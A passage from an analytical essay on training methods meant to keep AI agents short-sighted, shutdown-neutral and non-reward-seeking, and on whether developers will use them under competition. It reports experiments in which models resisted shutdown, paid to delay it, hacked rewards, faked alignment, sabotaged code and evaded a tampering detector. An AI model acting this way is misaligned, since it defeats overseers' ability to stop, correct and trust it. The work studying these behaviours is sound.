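Thornley and colleagues tested DReST on very simple agents in gridworlds, small mazes made of squares. In their main example, a run lasts 4 steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds 4 more. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run.

They scored the agents on two measures. NEUTRALITY is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, NEUTRALITY is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. USEFULNESS is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. For comparison, they also trained agents with an ordinary reward for coins. They trained ten agents with each reward, each for 131,072 runs.

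| Reward | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and, whether or not they pressed it, took the best coin they could reach. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents. Results were similar in eight other gridworlds.

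In a real task, nobody would know m exactly, so the researchers also left it out and gave the coins for the two lengths different values. One coin was always worth 1, and NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 as long as the other was worth between 0.1 and 10. A rough estimate of m may therefore be good enough.

The USEFULNESS score doesn't measure one drawback of the design. An agent that always presses the button collects 3 coins, while one that presses it half the time averages 2.5. If a long run offered a thousand coins, the DReST agent would still give it up half the time. Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying tax: you will either go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off having kept the money. The argument fails because paying affects whether you go to jail. The agent similarly ignores that pressing the button gives it more time.

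A robot vacuum cleaner that is neutral about how long it runs might let its battery go flat. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, recharging takes time away from cleaning and only makes the robot run longer, which it doesn't value, so it wouldn't recharge. Its maker could reward it for docking as part of the job, but would have to anticipate every case like this.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that USEFULNESS differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the everyday sense, because they prefer to do their job well in whatever time they have. Operators can also give an agent more time themselves. The loss of usefulness seems tolerable for short, supervised tasks, but larger for an agent that has to keep itself running for months.

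### Tests on language models

The first experiments trained a separate agent for each maze, so they couldn't show whether neutrality carries over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues trained neural-network agents on many mazes and tested them on new ones. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 on NEUTRALITY with two standard training algorithms, while agents given the ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents also did 11 and 17 per cent better on USEFULNESS, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from fitting the training mazes too closely.

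The researchers then trained four language models on 2,048 written questions. In a typical question, the model could shut down early or late and deliver better or worse work at either time. On new kinds of task, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on NEUTRALITY, while models with ordinary training scored below 0.06. All the models nearly always chose the better work.

The harder test used questions like the one about the legal summary, in which a model could pay to make a later shutdown more likely. The models had not seen gambles of this kind in training. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model paid, on the main test and on a second test where paying raised the expected score only slightly.

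| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 68 | 71 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98 | 93 | 91 | 73 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86 | 66 | 76 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 75 | 93 | 71 |

DReST moved every model in the direction the theory predicts. But a neutral agent would never pay to shift the odds of running for longer or shorter, and these models still paid in about two thirds of cases or more on the main test. They may have learned POST imperfectly, or they may pay to shift odds even when they have no preference about them. Thornley expects more capable agents not to do the latter, and these results neither confirm nor rule that out.

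Two results suggest that DReST did not simply make the models' answers more random. More randomness would push the figures towards 50 per cent, but two of the models fell below 50 on the second test. The DReST models also paid in only 3 to 8 per cent of answers when doing so would have lowered their expected score, close to the rate with ordinary training.

These figures replace earlier ones. In October 2026, the researchers reported that some of their first results for language models were partly due to the order of the answer options. They repeated the experiments with larger models, putting the options in random order and letting the models reason before answering.

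Answering a question about shutdown is also different from facing shutdown in the middle of a task. In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept working 88 to 95 per cent of the time. But when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared, so some of it may have come from unclear instructions.

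*ShutdownMod* (2026), on which Thornley also worked, tries to remove a similar ambiguity. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and lets the agent check a digital signature to confirm whether the request came from an authorised operator. An agent that carries on after a valid signature can't be excused because the request might have been fake. Testing DReST-trained models on such recordings would show whether they still stop when they have a real task to finish.

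## Does a lever set in training hold in the trained model?

A developer can set the discount rate to zero in the training code and still get a model that acts for the long term. Training scores a model's behaviour and adjusts its internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. That score is the training objective. The learned goal, which nobody writes down, is whatever the trained model steers towards, if anything.

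*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses the video game CoinRun as an example of an agent learning a different goal from the one its designers intended. The agent earned reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which goal its designers meant.

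The gap between an agent's training objective and the goals it learns can help or harm a designer. An agent trained to maximise long-term reward may not care about reward, and so have no reason to tamper with it. But training an agent only on its next reward may still give it goals about outcomes a year away.

### Do trained agents want reward?

Alex Turner led the work on the power-seeking theorems but now thinks people misunderstand what reward does. According to Turner's 2024 memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, reward in the most useful modern methods mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets a point for each patch of dirt. The point strengthens whatever led the robot to the dirt, such as recognising crumbs and driving towards them. On this view, the robot learns to seek crumbs but has no particular tendency to go after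 the counter that records its points, because training has never strengthened one.

Turner writes in his memo that nobody has yet used reinforcement learning to train a system that deliberately seeks to maximise reward. He regrets having "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because he believed the opposite.

Cohen defends that belief in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Cohen grants that an agent could become superhuman at chess just by trying to win, without considering reward. But an agent that keeps being dropped into unfamiliar video games, and plays each one 50 times, can't know in advance what scores points. It has to try things, see what raises the score and do more of that, which Cohen considers the same as deliberately optimising reward. Cohen argues that an agent that learned this strategy from games would then consider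 it in other settings and find that it worked there too.

Cohen's opponents replied that the agent could, like people, start with expectations about what counts as success in a game and revise them. Cohen answered that if reward measures success, this describes the same behaviour in different words. The opponents also pointed out that people rarely pursue the reward signals in their own brains. Cohen replied that this would matter only if people acquired all their goals through reinforcement learning, and they don't. Sexual attraction, for example, usually appears before any experience that could have reinforced it.

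The two sides disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. In the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how short-sighted training might produce long-term goals, Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if it works mostly by searching for plans and scoring them by reward, as the idealised agent AIXI does. The tampering argument is about agents of that kind. Turner's account better fits a network that has only learned which action suits which situation. But another commenter argues that training will favour networks that learn to plan, because a planner can avoid a mistake without making it first.

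Cohen argues convincingly that an agent that does well in unfamiliar games must be able to work out what raises its score. The argument is weaker about motive, because the agent might use this ability only in games. Cohen expects the agent to use it more widely because it works, but tampering can earn reward in training only if the agent finds a way to tamper there.

Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, because language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen thoughts about it. Turner's later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, distinguishes seeking reward for its own sake from finding unintended ways to pass a test, such as listing the expected answers. One commenter doubts that this is a natural distinction. Language models often find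 unintended ways to pass tests. On seeking reward for its own sake, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

If Turner is mostly right, closing off the reward channel guards against a motive that few agents will have, and designers still have to find out what the agents want instead. The case for MONA is less affected because it depends on which behaviour training reinforces. If the first step of a multi-step hack earns no reward, training doesn't reinforce that step, whether or not the agent cares about reward.

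### Hiding an incentive without removing it

The opposite problem is a short-sighted training method that produces far-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built very simple tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They count an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve performance, and as hidden if the learner doesn't act on it. Setting the discount factor γ to zero hides the incentive to invest in the future, but the future gain still exists, and a change elsewhere in the training process can reveal the incentive.

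In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the present reward and takes 1 from the next, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. At γ = 0 only the present reward counts, so the agent should defect. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the agent cooperated more often than it defected.

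Agents passed when they learned by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. The next experiment added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as how fast each one learns. Each learner still used γ = 0, but agents from large populations often learned to cooperate. More frequent selection made cooperation more common.

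One explanation is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the learners do. The researchers tested this with a different outer loop, which added up the rewards from a whole interval. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

That can't be the full explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. An agent that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so its latest reward is likely to be 0, while a habitual defector's is likely to be −0.5. Selecting agents on a single reward therefore still favours cooperators.

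This correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. The researchers also tried Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of how much each action earns. They set γ to zero and had the agent act at random 10 per cent of the time. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

The table of rewards shows how this can happen. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action. If the previous action matched the current one in a fraction m of the experiences behind each estimate, the agent would estimate the value of defecting as 0.5 − m and the value of cooperating as m − 1. Cooperating therefore looks better once m is above three quarters.

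In the earlier button puzzle, a myopic agent gave up reward because it took its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's choice. That behavior seemed to require unusual views about decision-making. Here, a basic algorithm behaved in much the same way without reasoning about itself.

In Krueger and colleagues' other test, a system predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best forecast is zero for both. But if the system forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next forecast easier. Ordinary training again passed, but population-based training with large populations often failed.

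### A remedy and a simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. They moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation went to whichever agent came next. This reduced cooperation almost to its level under ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with one-step intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

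The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation, in which a system recommended news articles to several types of user and tried to predict their clicks. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. The system could therefore become more accurate either by predicting better or by changing its audience.

Over 20 trials, population-based training made the system more accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests both faster and more overall. The audience usually ended up as a single type of user. Some change was built into the simulation, so the relevant comparison is with ordinary training. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only among systems that were more than 60 per cent accurate, and caused less among systems below that level. A test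 on a weak system might therefore have missed the problem.

The researchers designed these tiny environments to contain the incentive, so the results can't show how often it would matter in practice. They do show that developers can't confirm that a model is myopic just by finding γ = 0 in the code. Developers also have to check what else selects among their models. *Non-myopia stories* points out that engineers who compare training runs and keep the best settings are a kind of outer loop. A company that trains a myopic recommender but keeps whichever version retains the most users after six months is selecting for long-term effects. The essay leaves open whether such selection is strong enough to produce a far-sighted model.

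### Other sources of long-term goals

Language models learn from text by people who plan ahead. According to *Non-myopia stories*, a model asked how a particular executive would run a business might reproduce that person's long-term planning along with their style. A model trained on a short-term task could also end up playing a far-sighted character.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced systems that only imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, and they reply to six arguments that such systems might. In most of those arguments, part of an imitator could become a planner with its own aims. Cohen therefore expects agents trained on reward to seek it, but doesn't expect imitators to develop dangerous plans. But developers usually train language models further after they learn to imitate, so this reassurance covers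 only part of a language model's training.

A long-term goal may also be simpler than a short-term one. In the essay's example, an AI earns reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day. "Collect stamps" is a shorter instruction than "collect stamps until 11.59 tonight", and both lead to the same behaviour during the day. If training favours simpler goals, the AI may learn the goal without a deadline.

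An overseer's foresight can have a similar effect. Suppose a programmer rewards an AI for each feature it adds to an app, based on how many users the programmer expects the feature to attract. The AI could learn to make the same prediction and choose features accordingly. It would then be aiming at the company's growth, even though no reward ever arrived after the feature was finished. This is a concern for MONA, which relies on this kind of foresight. The concern is more serious if the AI's goal has become growth itself than if its goal is only to get the overseer's approval.

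Training could even favour a long-term goal because having one can improve short-term scores. Suppose the stamp collector wants only blue stamps. If it cares only about today, it passes up red ones and scores badly. If it also cares about its future, it may collect every colour for now so that training doesn't change it. Training would then reward the longer horizon. The essay suggests that lengthening the horizon might be easier than correcting the preference for blue. This is speculative and requires an AI that already understands how training works.

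### Training on whole answers

Language models first learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then often train them on scores for complete answers. Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment explain that this should lengthen a model's horizon because the score depends on every token in the answer, so training can favour a less likely first word if it leads to a better ending. This horizon is only one answer long, but the same reasoning applies to a task with hundreds of steps.

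One experiment tested whether early OpenAI language models look ahead to what they will have to write next. Each prompt asked the model to choose at random between answer A and answer B, one friendly and the other offensive. The letters themselves are harmless, so if a model avoided the letter of the offensive answer, that suggested it was looking ahead. Over 1,088 prompts, three of the four models with further training noticeably avoided that letter. The models that had only learned to predict text showed almost no preference.

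Murphy and Kinniment later realized that a myopic model could have done the same by learning to avoid any letter that appears next to offensive text. Their experiment therefore could not distinguish foresight from association. A developer who tests whether a trained model has a short horizon faces the same difficulty, because very different internal processes can produce the same answer.

### Goals that fit the training

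The power-seeking theorems cover every way of shuffling a reward function, including many that training would rule out. Krakovna and Kramar consider only goals compatible with training, which are those under which everything the trained agent does in the situations it trained on is the best action. They ask what an agent with such a goal would do in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on.

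Training doesn't determine how the agent values states it has never visited, so the rewards for those states can be shuffled without making a goal incompatible with training. If a compatible goal makes shutting down best, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can return to repeatedly produces another compatible goal that makes carrying on best. If there are n such states, every goal that makes shutdown best has n counterparts that make avoiding it best. At least n/(n + 1) of these goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least three quarters for a robot with three unfamiliar rooms.

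The discount rate affects how many states count. In this model the agent receives the reward for shutting down only once, so the swap works if the agent's discounted visits to the other state add up to more than 1. A robot that goes through a hall into a room and stays there has visits worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

which is more than 1 when γ is above 0.5. A room that takes ten steps to reach counts only if γ is above about 0.82. Lowering γ therefore weakens the result, but only if the trained agent really has the discount rate that the developers set. The proof uses a single γ throughout, so it doesn't cover a model that has learned to look further ahead than its training did.

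This partly answers Thorstad's objection that the theorems ignore designers, because the designers' choices now limit which goals count. But the result still assumes that every compatible goal is equally likely. Turner's memo quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope against this kind of counting. A network that has learned to add a small sample of the 100 million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 could answer the rest in any way, and almost all of those ways are wrong. In practice, networks learn to add. Training is more likely to find some solutions than others, so counting the possible solutions does little to predict which one it will find.

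The same could be true of goals. The agent in CoinRun went to the end of the level, which was a simple goal but not the intended one. That goal was not a random pick from all the goals that fitted its training. A preference for simple goals might therefore make a trained agent safer or more dangerous than we would expect from the count.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly make other assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal and that no state it knows from training is reachable from the new situation. They also assume that no state has a negative reward, because an agent that expected only bad things might prefer to shut down. Designers can reduce unfamiliarity by including many shutdowns in training and rewarding the agent for accepting them. A goal that favours resisting in those situations is then no longer compatible with training. But designers can't include every situation, and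 the theorem applies to the ones they leave out.

### When one habit spreads to others

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence about how training affects the trained model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about how to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on tasks Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its trainers' aims and trying to sabotage code.

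The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled conversations. Afterward, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was effective, and so was preventing the cheating.

A third remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the habit no longer spread to other misbehaviour. This result is the most revealing about the gap between reward and goal, because the same behaviour was rewarded whether or not the model was told it was acceptable. Nobody could have predicted the different outcomes from the reward function alone.

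This result strengthens the case for designs such as MONA that stop training from reinforcing hacks, since a hack may do harm beyond the bad work it produces. It also makes hacks that fit within one step more worrying, because MONA can't prevent them. The researchers told the model about cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without that help.

Google DeepMind researchers found that instructions can also change how a model responds to shutdown. Training with DReST can change this too, though less completely. Both results concern only shutdown, and it is unclear how far they apply to seeking money, access or influence.

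Safety training can also fail to carry over to new situations, as it did for the model that behaved well in conversations but not as an agent. If a developer trains a model on shutdown questions and then tests it on similar ones, a high score may be little evidence of how the model will behave in other situations.

### What developers can check

Some properties of a lever are visible in the code and the equipment, while others show up only in what the trained model does.

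| Lever | Developers can check in the set-up | They have to test in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Which later rewards affect each update, and what results they use to choose between models | Whether it gives up reward now for gains later |
| MONA | Whether overseers score each step before seeing its results | Whether it has adopted long-term aims from the overseers' scores |
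| Bounded goal | The cap or deadline in the reward function | Whether it stops when it has done enough |
| Protected reward channel | Who and what can reach the sensors, grades and reward program | Whether it looks for another way to influence them |
| DReST | The reward formula, and whether the model can see its earlier choices | Whether it stays neutral when a real task is at stake |
| Staying close to a trusted model | How far its outputs differ from the trusted model's | Whether the trusted model is safe in new situations |

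Limits applied while the model is running depend less on what it has learned. If a program ends every session after an hour and erases the model's notes, the model can't use those notes to carry a plan into the next session, whatever goals it has learned. Sealed rooms and restricted permissions work similarly. These limits can fail if the model finds a way around them, so they are most reliable while people understand everything it can do.

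Examining a model's internals could eventually reduce the need to infer its goals from its behaviour. Murphy and Kinniment, for example, thought they would need to do this to be certain how their models avoided the offensive answers.

For now, developers can give a trained model tests like those of Krueger and colleagues, in which it can accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. A model that accepts the loss acts as if it has a longer horizon than its developers intended. A model that refuses might be myopic, might not have noticed the opportunity, or might have recognised the test. Developers also need to repeat the tests whenever they change how they train or select their models, because adding an outer loop changed the result even though the reward and the discount rate stayed the same.

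## Will developers use the levers under competition?

A developer can train a model with a short horizon, check that the horizon held, and then lose customers to a company that did neither. Some people who accept that the levers could work therefore doubt that developers will keep using them. Their argument has four steps:

1. For some valuable tasks, an agent that plans far ahead is more useful than one that doesn't.
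2. A developer who uses a lever gives up some of that usefulness.
3. A developer who skips the lever gains money, customers or speed.
4. Over time, developers drop the levers or weaken them.

Competition threatens some levers more than others. An agent trained with MONA gives up good plans that its overseer can't foresee, and one trained with DReST gives up extra running time. But if a manufacturer moves a vacuum cleaner's dirt sensor out of the robot's reach, the robot cleans as well as before, so competition gives nobody a reason to move the sensor back.

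### Why people want far-sighted agents

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect developers to build AI systems that make and carry out plans. Many jobs people want done seem to need planning. Training a system to plan may also be the most efficient way to get good results on jobs that don't strictly need it. And planning may emerge in a sophisticated system even if no one wanted it. Carlsmith also expects demand for systems that aren't myopic, since many projects people would like to hand over are long.

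Carlsmith also lists reasons for doubt. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning, at least at present levels of performance, and a factory may do better with specialised machines than with a general planner.

In 2023, Alan Chan and colleagues named long-term planning as one of four properties that make a system more agentic, along with pursuing goals, affecting the world directly, and working from instructions that don't specify how to do the job. An assistant that books a whole holiday after a one-line request needs all four, which helps explain why commercial products tend to combine them.

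In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues more broadly that tool AIs will lose to agents, for two reasons. A tool AI only classifies, predicts or answers, so it has to wait for a person to approve and carry out each action, which makes it slower and less valuable. It will also be less intelligent, because an agent can learn to choose what to look at, what to compute and what to try next. An agent mapping a building, for example, can go and look at a corner it is unsure about, while a tool has only the photographs people give it.

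Gwern's argument is a strong one against relying on tools alone, but it supports the first step less well. A robot with γ = 0 still acts on its own, so it is an agent in Gwern's sense. To show that competition will also lengthen horizons, Gwern would have to add that valuable tasks reward planning ahead.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that laboratories are deliberately making AIs agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Yudkowsky and Soares also think engineers can't keep AIs docile just by wanting to, since training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more agentic. If they are right, a developer who wants to use a lever may have to work against the rest of the training.

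### Who gains and who loses

A loss of usefulness isn't enough to establish the third step, because skipping a lever also exposes the developer to accidents. Suppose a company earns an extra $10 million a year by skipping one, and this adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, ten times the gain. But if the company is worth $5 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. It still gains $5 million a year on average by skipping the lever, and other people bear most of the expected damage.

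Competitors can make a lever more expensive for a company to keep. If a rival has already skipped the lever and is taking customers, the company may lose $20 million a year by keeping it. A company that would have accepted a small loss for the sake of safety might not accept one that large.

An accident that killed everyone would kill the company's owners too, which gives them a strong reason to avoid it, but only if they believe it could happen. Companies will judge the risk differently, and those that think it smallest will be the most willing to go ahead.

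### Ten careless groups

Michael Cohen put numbers on this problem in 2022, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. His numbers are for "dangerously advanced" agents, which he defines as agents that could take over the world if they wanted to. He doesn't think human-level AI poses this danger, except by helping people build something stronger.

In Cohen's account, humanity survives the arrival of such agents in one of three ways:

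| Route to survival | Cohen's credence |
|---|---|
| Governments or other groups stop people from using dangerous agents | 48% |
| Fewer than ten careless groups of each kind ever run such agents | 3% |
| Careless groups run them, but at least one assumption of the tampering argument always fails | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

Cohen deliberately made these figures optimistic and added them as though no two of the routes could happen together. Their sum still leaves at least a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe.

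Cohen distinguishes two kinds of careless group. Some will believe that more or less any design is safe, and Cohen gives a 95 per cent chance that at least ten of these groups will eventually run a dangerously advanced long-term agent. Others will fear a catastrophe but won't try to break any of the six assumptions, because they haven't followed the argument, think it silly, or are busy with other worries. Cohen gives a 97 per cent chance that there will be at least ten of these. Both estimates cover only groups that want more than an imitation of a human, and assume that nobody stops them.

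Persuading every worried group to take care would raise Cohen's total only from 61 to 63 per cent, because the groups that see no danger would remain. Cohen's hope rests mostly on somebody stopping the careless groups, rather than on developers choosing well.

Cohen thinks many individual agents might break an assumption by accident, but the 10 per cent for luck is still low because a lever that some developers use by accident protects people only from those developers' agents. For example, he gives a 30 per cent chance that experimenting with the reward channel will not be worthwhile for at least 30 per cent of the careless groups' agents, but only a 3 per cent chance that it will not be worthwhile for 90 per cent of them.

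These figures are one researcher's judgements, written for a prize competition, and they depend on the tampering argument, which is disputed. If Turner is right that trained agents seldom try to maximise reward, the chance that an assumption always fails should be well above 10 per cent. But Cohen's point about careless groups requires only that many groups will be able to build these agents and that a few of them can do enormous harm, so it doesn't depend on the exact figures.

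### Ten developers and twenty

Suppose each developer independently uses a lever with probability 0.95. The chance that ten developers all use it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For twenty developers, it is about 0.36.

| Chance that each developer uses the lever | All ten do | All twenty do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The chance falls further if developers decide again with each new generation of models. Over three generations, ten developers would have to make 30 safe choices in total. If the probability of each is 0.95, the chance of all 30 is about 21 per cent.

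Real developers' decisions are correlated because they read the same research, hire one another's staff and watch the same rivals. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of a calm market, in which every developer uses the lever, and a 10 per cent chance of a race, in which each independently has a 50 per cent chance of using it. Any one developer still has a 95 per cent chance of using the lever, but the chance that all ten use it is now about 90 per cent, and it is about the same for twenty.

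Shared circumstances therefore make it more likely that every developer uses the lever, but also that many drop it together. In this example, at least five of the ten developers drop the lever about 6 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.01 per cent if they decided independently.

Imitation doesn't change the 0.60 chance that all ten developers keep the lever, because no developer can copy a rival until one has dropped it. But once one does, the others may follow quickly.

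One defector is also probably not enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer's agent would have to seek power, find an opportunity and overcome people's attempts to stop it. If each developer has a 0.05 probability of dropping the lever, and each one that does causes a catastrophe with probability 0.1, the probability that ten developers avoid a catastrophe is (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)¹⁰, or about 0.95. For twenty developers, it is about 0.90.

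Cohen's definition of a dangerously advanced agent assumes that the agent can win, which makes a single defecting developer much more dangerous. Whether anyone could build such an agent depends partly on what agents everyone else has. Tarsney's argument suggests that a general attraction to power predicts less about what an agent will do when many strong actors compete. Careful developers' agents might also help to contain a careless developer's agent, but they would have to be nearly as strong as that agent and still do what people wanted.

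### How long the tasks are now

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the best models' time horizon at about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would raise the 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

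The tasks are mostly in software and are tidier than ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was judged as a whole by people rather than scored by an automatic test.

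Companies are nevertheless using agents heavily. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers work with coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. It believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

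Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Some researchers spent as much as $23,000 a day on computing for their agents. This shows how much a leading company will spend on such work, though not whether the work was worth the money.

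Models also looked less capable in other tests on real work than on the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six leading models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. One extrapolation from METR's data gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

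Part of that gap may come from the choice of an 80 per cent threshold. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80 per cent at any task length. Naam considers both an objection about impossible tasks and the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of the others. Agents that complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks are also much more useful than the 12-minute figure suggests.

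Customers do want agents that can handle long tasks, so the first step of the competition argument looks sound. The figures show less clearly how much a developer would lose by using a lever. If customers can't yet trust any agent with a week of work, a developer whose agent has a shorter planning horizon loses little of that market. The loss would grow as agents became reliable enough to work unsupervised.

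### Long tasks without a long training horizon

An agent may be able to do long tasks even if nobody optimised it over a long horizon. METR warns that its time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own. When agents complete a task, they usually finish several times faster than people. The time horizon also doesn't measure how far ahead the training reward extended. Developers could train a model only on single steps, then run it in a loop that prompts the model for a plan, carries out each part and checks the result. Such a model might finish a 27-hour task even though no reward in training depended on more than one step.

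Whether developers will train models this way depends on what works best. The obvious way to train an agent on long tasks is to let it finish and reward it if the result is right. If a task takes 1,000 steps and the reward comes at the end, a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 leaves almost none of that reward for the first step. Keeping half of it requires a γ of about 0.9993. Developers who train on final results alone have to use a long horizon, or the agent will learn almost nothing about its early steps.

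MONA avoids this by having an overseer score every step. But if a person spent one minute on each of the 1,000 steps, scoring a single attempt would take nearly 17 hours, and training takes a great many attempts. A model could do the scoring instead if its judgement were good enough.

Recent AI progress gives developers a reason to reward final results rather than individual steps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted both fields, and computers can easily check the answers. A developer who has a free automatic test for a whole program has little commercial reason to pay people to judge each step.

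According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), however, reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work whose success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. If it takes a year to learn whether a direction was good, an expert's opinion today is a much easier training signal to get than the result. On such tasks, a method like MONA might compete on its merits.

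The experts would probably have to be people for now, because a model that can't yet recognise good research would be a poor overseer for one that is learning to do it. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An agent can work on long tasks without long-horizon training, but developers may not choose to build it that way. Their incentive to avoid such training is weakest in programming, where agents are now most capable.

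### Hacks that customers notice

Developers also have a selfish reason to use some levers, because reward hacking makes a product worse. A customer who asks for a sorting program won't pay for one that returns the list unchanged. In the earlier example, a company gained $10 million by skipping a lever and expected to lose $5 million from accidents. If reward hacking also cost it $8 million in lost customers, using the lever would be more profitable than skipping it.

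Hacks also create work for evaluators. METR searches its test runs for them automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs before it publishes a result. Anthropic's finding that cheating at programming tasks can lead to wider misbehaviour gives companies another reason to stop hacks during training.

However, a company will look for the cheapest remedy, which may not be a lever. It can repair the faulty test, add a monitor or tell the model not to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues advised most developers to improve their monitoring before turning to MONA. These remedies keep the long horizon, and they work best on hacks that people can see.

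In the movable-blocks experiment, an agent trained with a penalty for setting off a tampering detector often tampered without setting it off. A company that relied on that detector would have had no commercial reason to do more.

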